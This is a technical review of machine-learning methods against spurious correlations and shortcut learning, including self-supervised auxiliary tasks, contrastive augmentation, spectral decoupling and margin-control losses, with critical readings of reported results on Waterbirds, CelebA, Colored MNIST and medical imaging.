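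Other self-supervised tasks can replace the puzzle. In rotation prediction, the network predicts whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. As an auxiliary loss on PACS, it gave 72.1% accuracy, between ordinary training and JiGen. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that orientation is less informative in cartoons and sketches, which often show objects at odd angles. In their survey *Domain Generalization*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) warn that the task can do harm if the test images differ in rotation, because it makes features sensitive to rotation.

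Contrastive learning teaches a network to ignore alterations to an image instead of identifying them. It randomly alters, or augments, each image twice, and trains the network to give the two versions similar representations and different images dissimilar ones.

### What the mechanism predicts

Zhou and colleagues' intuitive explanation for the gains on unseen domains is that self-supervised tasks teach generic features that do not depend on the target task, so the network overfits less to its training domains. A task like the jigsaw puzzle could also counteract gradient starvation, because its loss does not depend on the classification margin. Even after the network has learned to classify a waterbird confidently from the lake in the background, the jigsaw loss can keep training the shared layers to recognise how the bird's neck joins its body.

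The self-supervised task affects which features the shared layers contain, but not which of them the object head uses. That head still learns from labels that the background predicts 95% of the time. When the correlation shifts, the original head should therefore improve little, and a large improvement should require a new head fitted to data without the correlation. If the shortcut is informative, like colour in Colored MNIST, the original head should not improve at all, however well the features represent shape. The self-supervised task may also strengthen the shortcut, because a shoreline helps in working out where tiles belong, just as a beak does.

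The experiments with JiGen do not test these predictions, because they concern unseen domains.

### Joint training and worst-group accuracy

Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, tested joint training on spurious correlations directly. They started from pretrained networks, a vision transformer for images and BERT for text, and fine-tuned them on the labels together with the task from their pretraining: filling in masked parts of the image or masked words. The examples for this second task came from the same training set, so the method used no additional data. They also added an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the activations h that feed the two heads:

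$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}+\alpha_{\text{aux}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}+\alpha_{\text{reg}}\left(\lVert h^{\text{end}}\rVert_1+\lVert h^{\text{aux}}\rVert_1\right)$$

The penalty comes from their analysis of a small artificial problem. Each input has one stable coordinate and one shortcut coordinate, both centred on +1 or −1, and the second task is to reconstruct the input after adding noise. If the network reconstructs each coordinate separately, the best weight for coordinate i is

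$$w_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

where μ is the distance of the two centres from zero, σ² is the variance around them and σ²_noise is the variance of the added noise. In their experiment the variance was 0.6 for the stable coordinate and 0.1 for the shortcut, with noise of variance 1. The weights are then 0.62 and 0.52, so reconstruction favours the stable feature. A network with enough capacity can represent both coordinates and still classify by the shortcut. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore limited the total size of the shared weights. With a tight limit, worst-group accuracy was 64% for classification alone and 94% with reconstruction. With a loose limit, it was 48% for classification alone and 0% with reconstruction.

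The argument assumes that the stable feature varies more than the shortcut. In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, the shortcut is ten times larger than the stable feature, and the same formula with the same noise gives weights of 0.99 for the shortcut and 0.50 for the stable feature. Reconstruction would then favour the shortcut, and a tight limit on the shared weights could worsen this.

The gains on real data were modest. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on a 5% sample of CivilComments, with standard deviations over five runs. Kulkarni and colleagues chose hyperparameters and stopping points using either average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels, or worst-group validation accuracy.

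| Training | Waterbirds, no group labels | Waterbirds, validation groups | CivilComments sample, no group labels | CivilComments sample, validation groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.1 ± 4.6 | 85.4 ± 1.4 | 51.6 ± 5.6 | 67.4 ± 2.1 |
| ERM + L1 | 82.0 ± 5.4 | 86.4 ± 1.4 | 51.6 ± 4.0 | 66.3 ± 1.6 |
| ERM + masked task | 80.1 ± 4.6 | 85.3 ± 2.4 | 58.3 ± 6.6 | 68.5 ± 0.4 |
| ERM + masked task + L1 | 83.3 ± 3.4 | 87.5 ± 2.7 | 53.7 ± 4.3 | 69.4 ± 1.7 |

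On Waterbirds, the masked task gave no improvement without the penalty, while the penalty alone gave about half of the combined gain. On the comments, the masked task helped alone, and without group labels it did better alone than with the penalty. The combination beat ERM in all four comparisons, but by only 2.0 to 3.2 points, about as much as results varied between runs. Using group labels for model selection helped more, raising ERM by 5.3 points on Waterbirds and 15.8 on the comments.

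On the full CivilComments dataset, the combined method reached 68.2%, against 61.3% for ERM. But the ERM figure came from another paper with its own tuning, so the 2.0-point gain in the controlled comparison on the sample is a better measure of the improvement. On MultiNLI, where a classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another and negation words act as the shortcut, the combined method scored 69.7%, against 67.6% for ERM. Group DRO, which uses group labels in training to minimise the loss of the worst group, reached 78.0% on MultiNLI and 93.9% on Waterbirds.

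The gains also depended on pretraining. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained from scratch on Waterbirds and selected models without group labels, worst-group accuracy was 4.5% for ERM and 1.7% for the combined method. On the comments sample, the figures were 31.1% and 31.3%. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that a network cannot learn to fill in masked images or text from so few examples, and that a task it cannot solve does not constrain its features. The joint loss may therefore help mainly by preserving features learned in pretraining.

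### What self-supervised pretraining retains

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, examined features and heads separately. They trained networks with labels, with self-supervised methods that match two augmented versions of each image, and as autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct each image. They then froze each network and fitted two linear heads to its features, one on data with the training correlation and one on data without it. The difference between the two heads' accuracy on shifted test data, which they call linear head bias, measures how much of a failure is due to the head.

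One dataset, from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, combines a digit and a photograph in each image, and either half is enough to determine the label in training. Another contained coloured shapes whose colour fully predicted their shape in training. The table gives average accuracy on the harder feature, the photograph or the shape, when it was no longer correlated with the easier one. The accuracies for the original head were calculated by subtracting the linear head bias.

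| Features | Photograph, refitted head | Photograph, original head | Shape, refitted head | Shape, original head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 86.1% | 51.3% | 82.7% | 33.4% |
| Autoencoder | 79.9% | 50.6% | 52.5% | 33.4% |
| Supervised | 51.5% | 50.7% | 44.0% | 33.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

This is what the mechanism predicts. Self-supervised features contained much more information about the photograph and the shape, but a head fitted to the correlated data made no use of it. Because the correlation was perfect, the training labels fit both features equally well and gave no basis for choosing between them. The improvement appears only if labelled data that breaks the correlation is available.

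Self-supervised features also lost their advantage over supervised ones when the correlation was imperfect. With correlation coefficients of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 between colour and shape, refitted heads recognised the shape perfectly from both kinds of features. The examples that broke the correlation were enough for ordinary supervised training to learn the shape. Shi and colleagues did not test values between 0.75 and 1, where a dataset like Waterbirds would lie.

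Their results on realistic images were mixed. They resampled two *WILDS* datasets so that the source of an image fully determined its label in training. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides, refitted heads reached 80.9% with self-supervised features, 83.1% with autoencoders and 73.4% with supervised features. On FMoW, a set of satellite images scored by worst-group accuracy, they reached 26.9% with self-supervised features, 18.3% with autoencoders and 25.7% with supervised features. The autoencoders' result on FMoW contradicts the paper's general conclusion that unsupervised methods consistently do better under extreme shifts. Without resampling, supervised features led on FMoW, with 35.6% against 29.6% for self-supervised ones. The test images in both datasets also come from new hospitals or a later period, so the scores do not measure correlation shift alone.

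Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, reached a more negative conclusion with imperfect correlations. They trained networks from scratch with SimSiam, which trains the representations of two augmented versions of an image to agree without contrasting them with other images. They then fitted linear heads to group-balanced data, so any remaining weakness should come from the features. Their five datasets included a Colored MNIST without label noise; MetaShift, in which cats appear mostly indoors and dogs outdoors; and Spurious CIFAR-10, in which the colour of lines drawn on the photographs correlates with the class.

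| Dataset | SimSiam, average | SimSiam, worst group | Supervised, average | Supervised, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 81.9% | 77.5% | 91.9% | 81.7% |
| Colored MNIST | 82.1% | 80.7% | 98.4% | 94.9% |
| MetaShift | 55.8% | 42.3% | 89.8% | 83.5% |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 75.1% | 43.4% | 89.9% | 79.6% |
| Waterbirds | 50.7% | 48.3% | 67.9% | 41.1% |

Supervised features had higher worst-group accuracy than SimSiam features on four of the five datasets, but not all of SimSiam's low scores are evidence that it relied on a shortcut. On Waterbirds its average accuracy was about chance, so its features contained almost no usable information about the birds. The network was trained from scratch on fewer than 5,000 images, which may have been too few. In the same paper, a larger SimSiam network pretrained on ImageNet reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.3% on Waterbirds. Spurious CIFAR-10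 provides clearer evidence of a shortcut, because SimSiam classified three-quarters of all test images correctly but fewer than half of those in the worst group.

Balancing the groups during pretraining did not reliably help. Repeating rare examples until all groups were equally common raised worst-group accuracy by 4.1 points on CelebA and 2.7 on MetaShift, but lowered it by 5.3 on Colored MNIST and 19.4 on Spurious CIFAR-10. Discarding common examples produced a similar pattern of gains and losses, and left less data to learn from.

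### How augmentations select features

Hamidieh and colleagues attribute these failures partly to the augmentations. A method that matches two versions of an image favours features that the augmentations leave unchanged. Random colour changes would remove colour from the representation, while a small crop may cut off a bird's bill but leave plenty of water in the background. If the augmentations damage the stable feature more often than the shortcut, the network learns to match the two versions using the shortcut, even when all groups are equally common.

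They measured this by training classifiers to distinguish pairs of groups and testing them on augmented images. A high error rate means the augmentations make the two groups hard to tell apart. On Waterbirds, the error was 25.3% for groups with the same background but different birds, and 11.2% for groups with the same kind of bird but different backgrounds. Augmentation therefore obscured the bird more than the background. The other three datasets showed the same order, with 10.4% against 3.7% on CelebA, 31.6% against 8.3% on Colored MNIST, and 16.3% against 13.6% on MetaShift.

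A simplified model shows how this affects the features. Suppose there are four equally common groups, and let each pair of images have a weight that reflects how likely augmentation is to produce both from the same original. Write ρ for the weight between images in the same group, s for images that share only the shortcut, c for images that share only the class, and γ for images that share neither. A contrastive loss that factorises the matrix of these weights gives the shortcut and the class the strengths

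$$\sqrt{\rho+s-c-\gamma}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\rho+c-s-\gamma}$$

The shortcut is stronger whenever s exceeds c. For illustration, suppose ρ is 1 and the other weights are set to the error rates on Waterbirds (s = 0.25, c = 0.11 and γ = 0.08). This gives 1.03 for the shortcut and 0.88 for the class. A head trained on correlated data would then tend to rely on the shortcut, as in the maximum-margin account.

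However, the model does not fully explain the experimental results. Its representation retains both features, so a head trained on balanced data could separate the classes perfectly. If such a head has low accuracy, there must be an additional cause, such as a representation too small to hold both features or too little training data.

The choice of augmentations can also build knowledge of the shortcut into the method. Hamidieh and colleagues left random colour changes out of SimSiam's usual augmentations, and Shi and colleagues left them out for the coloured figures. Including them might have removed the shortcut and made the method look robust. In deployment, practitioners may not know which augmentation would remove the shortcut.

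Hamidieh and colleagues proposed a remedy that does not require such knowledge. They pruned small weights from the later layers of one of the two branches that process the augmented versions, which is meant to stop features that depend on those weights from helping to match the branches. Worst-group accuracy on MetaShift averaged 60.3% across the five best pruning settings, compared with 42.3% without pruning. On Waterbirds the average rose from 48.3% to 51.9%, but on Colored MNIST it fell from 80.7% to 77.2%. Their headline results, which use the best setting, are harder to interpret because the worst-group accuracy on MetaShift (79.6%) is higher than the average accuracy reported beside it (70.1%), which is impossible for a single model.

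### Sampling by learning speed

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, propose that self-supervised networks come to rely on spurious correlations through a process similar to gradient starvation. When two attributes usually occur together, a network can tell most images apart by the easier attribute. Images that break the pattern require the harder one, but are too few to affect training much. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which most images of a class carried the same type of noise, the network's representations of two augmented versions of an image became similar more slowly if the image did not have its class's usual noise.

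Their remedy samples such images more often, without group labels. For each image i it keeps a running average s_i of the similarity between its augmented versions, as a measure of how well the network has learned it. After a warm-up period, the probability of sampling the image is proportional to

$$\max\bigl(0,\;s^{*}-\gamma(s_i-s^{*})\bigr)$$

where s* is a chosen percentile of the scores and γ, unrelated to the weight in the previous model, controls how strongly the method favours slow images. With s* = 0.5 and γ = 2, for example, an image with a score of 0.4 has a weight of 0.7, one with 0.6 has a weight of 0.3, and one with 0.75 or more is not sampled until the weights change.

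Zhu and colleagues applied this to SimCLR, a contrastive method, and fitted the final head to the same correlated data. Accuracy on test images with random noise rose from 44.1% to 48.0% when 95% of the training images followed the correlation, and from 23.0% to 24.2% when 99.5% did. Three other self-supervised methods also improved by a few points at the 95% level. On CelebA, the share of blond men that the classifier recognised as blond rose only from 37.2% to 38.9%. Some of the remaining error may come from the head, since it was also trained on the correlated data.

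These gains seem to conflict with the large losses from repeating rare examples on Spurious CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that fully balancing a 95%/5% split repeats each rare image 19 times as often as a common one, which encourages memorisation. Learning-speed sampling adjusts its weights during training and stops favouring an image once the network has learned it. The experiments also used different shortcuts and data for the heads, so they do not establish this explanation.

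### Changing the background between views

If augmentations determine which features survive, an augmentation that changes only the shortcut should work better than a random crop. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) builds such augmentations with generative models. For Waterbirds, the method locates the bird in each image, cuts it out and uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to generate four new backgrounds around it: an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest. Contrastive training then teaches the network to match two images of the same bird on different backgrounds. The method starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet and, unlike JiGen, completes this contrastive stage before fine-tuning on the labels.

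Fine-tuning begins with two warm-up passes of group-balanced ERM and continues with group DRO, which requires group labels. It uses lower learning rates for the earlier layers to preserve the features from the contrastive stage. The table shows the results on Waterbirds, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% |
| Group DRO alone | 91.6% |
| Full method | 92.5% |
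| Without the contrastive stage | 89.6% |
| Without the warm-up | 87.7% |
| Without separate learning rates | 85.8% |

The full method improves on ERM by 21.7 points, but group DRO alone accounts for 20.8 of them. The remaining 0.9 points are less than the standard deviation between group DRO runs, which is 1.3. Removing the contrastive stage reduces the gain by 2.9 points, which supports the claim that the generated images are more useful for matching than as extra labelled examples. But without that stage, the method does worse than group DRO on the original images, so the contrastive stage may partly make up for harm done by the generated images or other training choices.

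Incorrect group labels could cause such harm. The paper assigns each generated image to a group according to its new background, which should greatly increase the number of waterbirds on land. But its table lists exactly five times the original number in every group, including only 280 waterbirds on land, up from 56. Leaving each generated image in its original's group would produce these counts. If training used those labels, group DRO treated many waterbirds on generated lakes as waterbirds on land.

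The method beat group DRO by a wider margin on MetaShift (81.7% against 67.1%) and on a set of foxes and wolves from NICO++ (87.4% against 76.1%). The test backgrounds in both datasets were absent from the original training data, so the gains involve diversity shift as well as spurious correlations. Yadav and colleagues ran ablations only on Waterbirds, and never removed just the generated images or just group DRO. Their results therefore do not show whether the larger gains come from more varied backgrounds, contrastive matching or the changes to fine-tuning.

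## Spectral decoupling, a penalty on large outputs

A self-supervised task leaves the classification loss unchanged and adds a second source of gradient. Spectral decoupling (SD) changes the classification loss itself, so that a network stops gaining from ever greater confidence. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed it in *Gradient Starvation* as a remedy for the effect they describe there. With labels of +1 and −1, the loss for an input x with logit f(x) becomes

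$$\ln\left(1+e^{-y f(x)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}f(x)^2$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty takes one extra line of code and requires no group or environment labels. In its original form it replaces weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights.

### How the penalty removes coupling

The derivation uses the linearised network of the starvation theory, with weights θ and logits f = Φθ. It begins by rewriting the log-loss of an example with margin m as a maximum over a new variable α between 0 and 1:

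$$\ln(1+e^{-m})=\max_{\alpha}\,\bigl[-\alpha\ln\alpha-(1-\alpha)\ln(1-\alpha)-\alpha m\bigr]$$

The maximum lies at α = 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin. This α scales the example's gradient, so it measures how much training signal the example still provides. Solving for the margin gives m = ln((1−α)/α).

With weight decay of strength λ, the best weights are a sum over the training examples, each weighted by its α. Multiplying these weights by YΦ = USVᵀ gives the margins, and the condition for the trained network becomes

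$$\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}=\frac{1}{\lambda}\,U S^2 U^{\top}\alpha$$

Here α is a vector with one entry per example. The matrix US²Uᵀ mixes these entries, so the signal left in one example depends on every example that shares features with it. This coupling, in which strong features (those with large values in S) have the most influence, leads to starvation.

With the penalty on logits, the best weights satisfy a different equation, ΦᵀYα = λΦᵀΦθ. If no example's row in Φ is a combination of the others, which requires at least as many weights as examples, every margin equals α/λ and the condition becomes

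$$\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}=\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}$$

U and S have dropped out, so each example has its own equation. Pezeshki and colleagues checked this on two examples with two coupled features. When they raised the strength of one feature from 2 to 6, the trained network's response to the other fell under weight decay but not under SD.

This result describes the end of training. Pezeshki and colleagues note that α need not follow the same path as the weights during optimisation. In ordinary gradient descent, the gradient of the penalty passes through the same matrix Φ as the gradient of the log-loss, so strong features still grow faster.

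The end state also fixes only the margin of each training example, which any feature can supply. A linearised network with more weights than examples, trained from zero logits without weight decay, ends with the smallest change in weights that gives every example the same margin. Squared-error training with two fixed targets would produce the same function up to scale. Lim and colleagues found a similar link between strong logit penalties and squared error on clustered data, where squared-error training still favours the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues suspect that squared error also avoids starvation, but they object that someone must choose the targets in advance, even though some pictures of cats look more like cats than others.

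### The best margin

Take λ = 0.1. Since the label is +1 or −1, f² equals m², and the loss of an example is ln(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.05m². Without the penalty, this loss would keep falling as the margin grew. With it, the loss is lowest where

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}=0.1\,m$$

which gives m ≈ 1.63. At that point the gradient of the log-loss is still 0.163, compared with 0.018 at a margin of 4. Every example therefore keeps some training signal, although at the best margin the penalty exactly offsets it.

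Pezeshki and colleagues explain the benefit intuitively. A network can reduce the loss on an example by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning a new one, and the penalty discourages extra confidence. This intuition needs a qualification, because the penalty does not always strengthen the gradient on the unlearned feature. In the earlier example of 100 images, 95 of which fit the background rule, a network that has learned only the background stops at a background contribution to the logit of 1.43 with λ = 0.1, compared with 2.94 without the penalty. Its lower confidence leaves a larger log-loss gradient on the 95 ordinary images, but the penalty cancels the difference. The net gradient on the bird feature is 0.05 for each ordinary image and 0.95 for each exception, a total of 9.5, the same as without the penalty.

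The penalty makes a difference later, once the network has begun to use the bird. In ordinary training, the bird's contribution grows without limit, while the background's settles at about 1.47. With the penalty, the best solution takes 1.63 from the bird and nothing from the background, because any contribution from the background would make the margins unequal. In this simple case, SD removes the shortcut from the final solution without strengthening the initial signal for the stable feature.

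### Colored MNIST

Pezeshki and colleagues pooled the two training environments of Colored MNIST and trained small networks on them. They compared SD with invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and risk extrapolation (REx), two methods that use environment labels.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| SD | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| IRM | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
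| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

SD thus matched methods that had more information in training. But all the methods were tuned using the test environment, where the colours are mostly reversed. The tuned version of SD used a penalty coefficient of 0.00002, switched on after 450 of 2,000 steps. Pezeshki and colleagues therefore present the result only as a probe of how far SD can control which features a network learns. They add that ordinary overfitting also begins at step 450, so it might be possible to find the setting without test data.

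They then removed colour or shape from the test images to see what each network had learned. On coloured images without a digit, ERM and SD both scored 9.4%, close to the 10% that a classifier based on colour would get. IRM scored 49.6%, as expected of a network that ignores colour. SD had therefore learned to use colour, as ERM had.

The two networks differed in confidence, which Pezeshki and colleagues measured by the entropy of the predicted probabilities. Entropy is zero when a network is certain, and on the coloured blanks it was 0.00 for ERM and 0.41 for SD. If entropy was measured in nats, 0.41 corresponds to a confidence of about 86%, close to the 85% reliability of colour in the training data. When the images contained both colour and a digit, ERM scored 23.9% and SD 67.2%. Pezeshki and colleagues conclude that SD learns both features and that shape outweighs colour when the two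 conflict. The evidence for how much weight SD gives each feature is somewhat indirect, because the training data contained nothing like a blank image.

### Why the optimum still follows colour

The penalty alone cannot explain this result. Consider a model flexible enough to choose a separate logit f for every input, and let p be the probability of the label +1 for that input in the training distribution. The expected loss is

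$$p\ln(1+e^{-f})+(1-p)\ln(1+e^{f})+\frac{\lambda}{2}f^2$$

and it is lowest where

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}+\lambda f=p$$

The left side increases with f and equals ½ when f is zero. The best logit is therefore positive when p is above ½ and negative when p is below ½, for any λ. The penalty makes predictions less confident without changing the predicted label.

In the Colored MNIST training data, the label that colour indicates is correct 94% of the time when shape agrees and 65% when it does not. The best penalised model therefore always predicts the label that colour indicates, and would score about 10% at test. With λ = 0.1, the penalty reduces colour's contribution to the logit from 1.73 to 0.93 and shape's from 1.10 to 0.48, so colour gains influence relative to shape.

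SD's score of 68.4% must therefore have another cause. Its training accuracy of 70.0% also shows that the network was far from the optimum, since colour alone would give 85% and full memorisation 100%. The order in which features change during training may have led to a temporary state in which shape dominates, or the network may have been unable to fit the data more closely. Tuning on the test environment would then have selected the settings that produced such a state. The experiments do not show which explanation is correct.

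This argument against SD does not apply to Waterbirds, because the bird determines the label. This means p is 0 or 1 for every image, and the best penalised model predicts from the bird.

### CelebA and the class-specific penalty

For CelebA, Pezeshki and colleagues used a variant with a separate strength and a separate target for each class:

$$\frac{\lambda_y}{2}\bigl(f(x)-\gamma_y\bigr)^2$$

A ResNet-50 trained with ERM had an average accuracy of 94.61% and a worst-group accuracy of 40.35%. The class-specific penalty lowered average accuracy to 91.64% and raised worst-group accuracy to 83.24%. Group DRO, which uses group labels in training, reached 87.78% on the worst group. Learning from Failure, which trains two networks at once, reached 81.24%.

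Pezeshki and colleagues set the variant's four hyperparameters to the values that gave the best worst-group performance, which were λ = 0.088 and γ = 0.44 for dark hair and λ = 0.012 and γ = 2.5 for blond hair. They introduced separate values for each hair colour because dark-haired people outnumber blond people by more than five to one. They say the variant worked better than the plain penalty on this task, but their results table doesn't include the plain penalty.

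These values may help for a reason unrelated to gender. If a positive logit means blond, the loss is lowest at a logit of about −1.55 for dark hair and +4.0 for blond hair. The midpoint of these logits is about +1.2, well above the decision threshold of zero, so the network will tend to label ambiguous images blond. This would raise accuracy on blond men, the worst group, even if the network relied on gender as much as before. The lower average accuracy fits this explanation, but it would also fit a real reduction in the use of gender.

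### Margin control

Puli and colleagues explain SD without the starvation theory. A model that relies on a shortcut has smaller margins on the examples where the shortcut fails than on the others, so a loss that favours equal margins discourages the shortcut. A stable feature that determines the label has no such exceptions. They call these losses margin control, and include SD and three new losses in the group. All four modify the log-loss so that it rises again beyond some margin. In the table, σ(t) is 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and T and u are hyperparameters.

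| Loss | Change to the log-loss | Margin with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| SD | adds λf² | 1.18 for λ = 0.1 |
| marg-log | adds λ ln(1 + f²) | 2.65 for λ = 0.1 |
| σ-damp | replaces m with m(1 − σ(m/T)) | 1.28T |
| σ-stitch | replaces m with 2u − m when m exceeds u | u |

Puli and colleagues write SD without the factor ½, so a given λ makes the penalty twice as strong as in the original formula and the best margin smaller. On their linear task, where ERM stayed below chance, SD reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 passes through the data. A two-layer network also reached 100% on similar data.

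In linear models, SD removes the advantage of a feature with a large scale. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, prove that for centred data and a target of zero, SD is the same as logistic regression with weight decay after a rescaling that gives every direction in the data equal variance. In the linear task, the shortcut needs only a hundredth of the stable feature's squared weight to give the same margin, so weight decay penalises it less. SD penalises the squared logit instead, so the penalty is the same for both features and the shortcut has no advantage to offset the examples it gets wrong.

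Large networks complicate this account because, as Puli and colleagues acknowledge, many different functions give all training examples the same margin. One such function uses the background for most images and memorises the exceptions. Their experiments with large networks combine margin control with weight decay, which has to select among these functions, and no theorem guarantees that it selects one that uses the stable feature.

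### Learning rate and weight decay

On CelebA, Puli and colleagues obtained a worst-group accuracy of 81.4% with SD and 72.8% with ERM. This gain of about 9 points compares with about 43 in the original paper. The two papers' SD scores differ by less than 2 points, so the gain is smaller almost entirely because the ERM baseline is better.

The original experiment followed the setup of Sagawa and colleagues, whose own ERM score was 41.1%. Puli and colleagues instead used worst-group accuracy on validation data to choose among two learning rates and four strengths of weight decay, and to decide when to stop training. These choices changed the ERM score by more than 20 points. Only two of the eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay brought ERM above 60%, while every margin-control method exceeded 70% with all eight. The comparison somewhat favours margin control, because Puli and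 colleagues also tuned each margin-control method's own hyperparameters for every combination, and ERM has none.

They suggest that a high learning rate and strong weight decay can have a similar effect to margin control. Large margins require large weights, which weight decay limits, and a high learning rate makes the optimisation too unstable to settle on them. Their best ERM model came from epoch 13 of a run with high values of both. Its loss was about 0.4 both on examples that fit the shortcut and on the exceptions, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.7. In a run with lower values, the loss was clearly higher on the exceptions than on the other examples. These loss curves fit the explanation, but they come from only two settings, and early stopping may also have kept the margins small.

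The size of the remaining gain is uncertain. Each score is an average over two runs, and the standard deviation for ERM on CelebA is 9.4 points, so the two ERM runs must have differed by at least 13 points. The better one may have scored nearly as well as spectral decoupling.

### Selection without group labels

The scores above still depend on group labels in the validation data. Puli and colleagues repeated the comparison, this time selecting models by average validation accuracy, with equal weight for each class and no use of groups. They included two methods that first train an ERM model to guess which examples are exceptions. Just Train Twice (JTT) then trains a second model with more weight on the examples the first one got wrong. Correct-n-Contrast (CNC) trains the second model to give similar representations to examples that share a label but seem to differ in the shortcut. The table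 shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | CelebA, validation groups | Waterbirds, validation groups | CivilComments, validation groups | CelebA, no groups | Waterbirds, no groups | CivilComments, no groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| JTT | 75.2 | 71.7 | 69.9 | 53.3 | 71.7 | 53.4 |
| CNC | 81.1 | 68.0 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| SD | 81.4 | 80.5 | 69.9 | 70.3 | 78.7 | 67.8 |
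| marg-log | 82.8 | 78.2 | 68.4 | 74.2 | 77.9 | 66.8 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 | 75.9 | 67.8 | 76.7 | 74.5 | 66.0 |

Without group labels, SD beat ERM by 12.8 points on CelebA, 9.6 on Waterbirds and 7.1 on CivilComments. On CelebA, however, SD scored 11 points lower than it did when models were selected by worst-group accuracy. JTT dropped 22 points and fell below ERM. SD also trains faster than the two-stage methods. An epoch on CelebA took about 20 minutes with ERM or margin-control methods such as SD, 80 with JTT and 180 with CNC.

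Puli and colleagues argue that average validation accuracy can identify a good model if the stable feature determines the label, since only a model that relies mainly on it can reach the highest accuracy. This reasoning fails when the shortcut is informative. On Colored MNIST, a model that uses colour would score higher on validation data with the training correlations than one that ignores it.

CelebA only partly meets the condition. Puli and colleagues trained a σ-damp model on a subsample with groups of equal size, so that gender no longer predicted hair colour, but it reached only 89% accuracy on the worst group. They found many wrongly labelled images among the errors, such as blond people labelled as not blond.

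All these experiments used class-specific versions of the losses, because more than three-quarters of the examples in each dataset belong to one class. For SD, Puli and colleagues fixed λ at 0.1 and searched over a target for each class. So some of the gain could come from a shift between classes, as in the original CelebA experiment, though class-balanced selection should give ERM part of that benefit.

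### Medical images

Medical images were a harder test for SD, and the results were more mixed. In *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021) first added a shortcut to images of prostate tissue by cutting 16 small squares out of 25% of the benign training images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones. In the test set, all of the cancerous images and none of the benign ones had the cutouts. Networks trained with weight decay reached 75.2% accuracy, and those trained with SD reached 83.7%. In a control experiment with cutouts in all training images, networks reached 87.5%.

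The plain penalty did not improve accuracy. The gain came from the class-specific variant, whose four hyperparameters Pohjonen and colleagues tuned on the test set. Small changes to these values significantly reduced the gain. The chosen penalty was about 140 times stronger for benign images than for cancerous ones. Such an imbalance can shift predictions towards cancer, and in this test a network that relies on the shortcut mistakes cancerous images for benign ones. The share of cancers that the networks detected rose from 52.3% to 71.5%. Maps of the image regions that influenced the predictions did not differ significantly between SD and weight decay, so there is little direct evidence that SD changed which features the networks used.

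The plain penalty did help when the appearance of the images changed. Pohjonen and colleagues trained networks on slides from a hospital in Helsinki and tested them on four datasets increasingly unlike the training data. SD improved accuracy by 0.35, 1.0, 3.6 and 9.5 points, with the largest gain on slides from a Dutch hospital. Differences in staining explain part of that gain. Adjusting the Dutch slides to match the Helsinki stains raised the accuracy of networks trained with weight decay by 7.5 points, but they were still less accurate than the SD networks were on the unadjusted slides. SD also raised accuracy by up to 12.4 points on artificially blurred images. These results mainly concern diversity shift, so they support SD as a method for domain generalisation more than as a remedy for correlation shift.

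In a further experiment, with a more natural shortcut, Pohjonen and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, first on positive and negative cases from similar sources. They then added a much larger collection of negative cases from a single hospital, so a network could often get the right answer by recognising the hospital. They measured performance on outside data by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The paper is inconsistent about which method scored higher, but adding the new images lowered both methods' scores by almost the same amount, 0.065 and 0.067. Pohjonen and colleagues conclude that SD did not prevent shortcut learning here.

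### A shortcut that changes over time

In continual learning, a network trains on a sequence of tasks with limited access to earlier data. If the shortcut changes from task to task while the stable feature remains, the network could in principle learn from the sequence which feature to rely on. Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, tested this with CIFAR-10 photographs divided into two classes, one of vehicles and horses and the other of the remaining animals. Each training image could contain a 2 × 2 pixel square whose colour indicated the class. The two colours changed with each of ten tasks, and the test images had no squares.

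When every training image had a square, SD did better than simply continuing to train on each new task. It also beat replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training data. Lesort combined SD with the same kind of replay, so the improvement over replay is due to the penalty. But accuracy varied greatly during training, and all methods averaged below 70% over the sequence, whereas a network trained on images without squares reached 96.73%.

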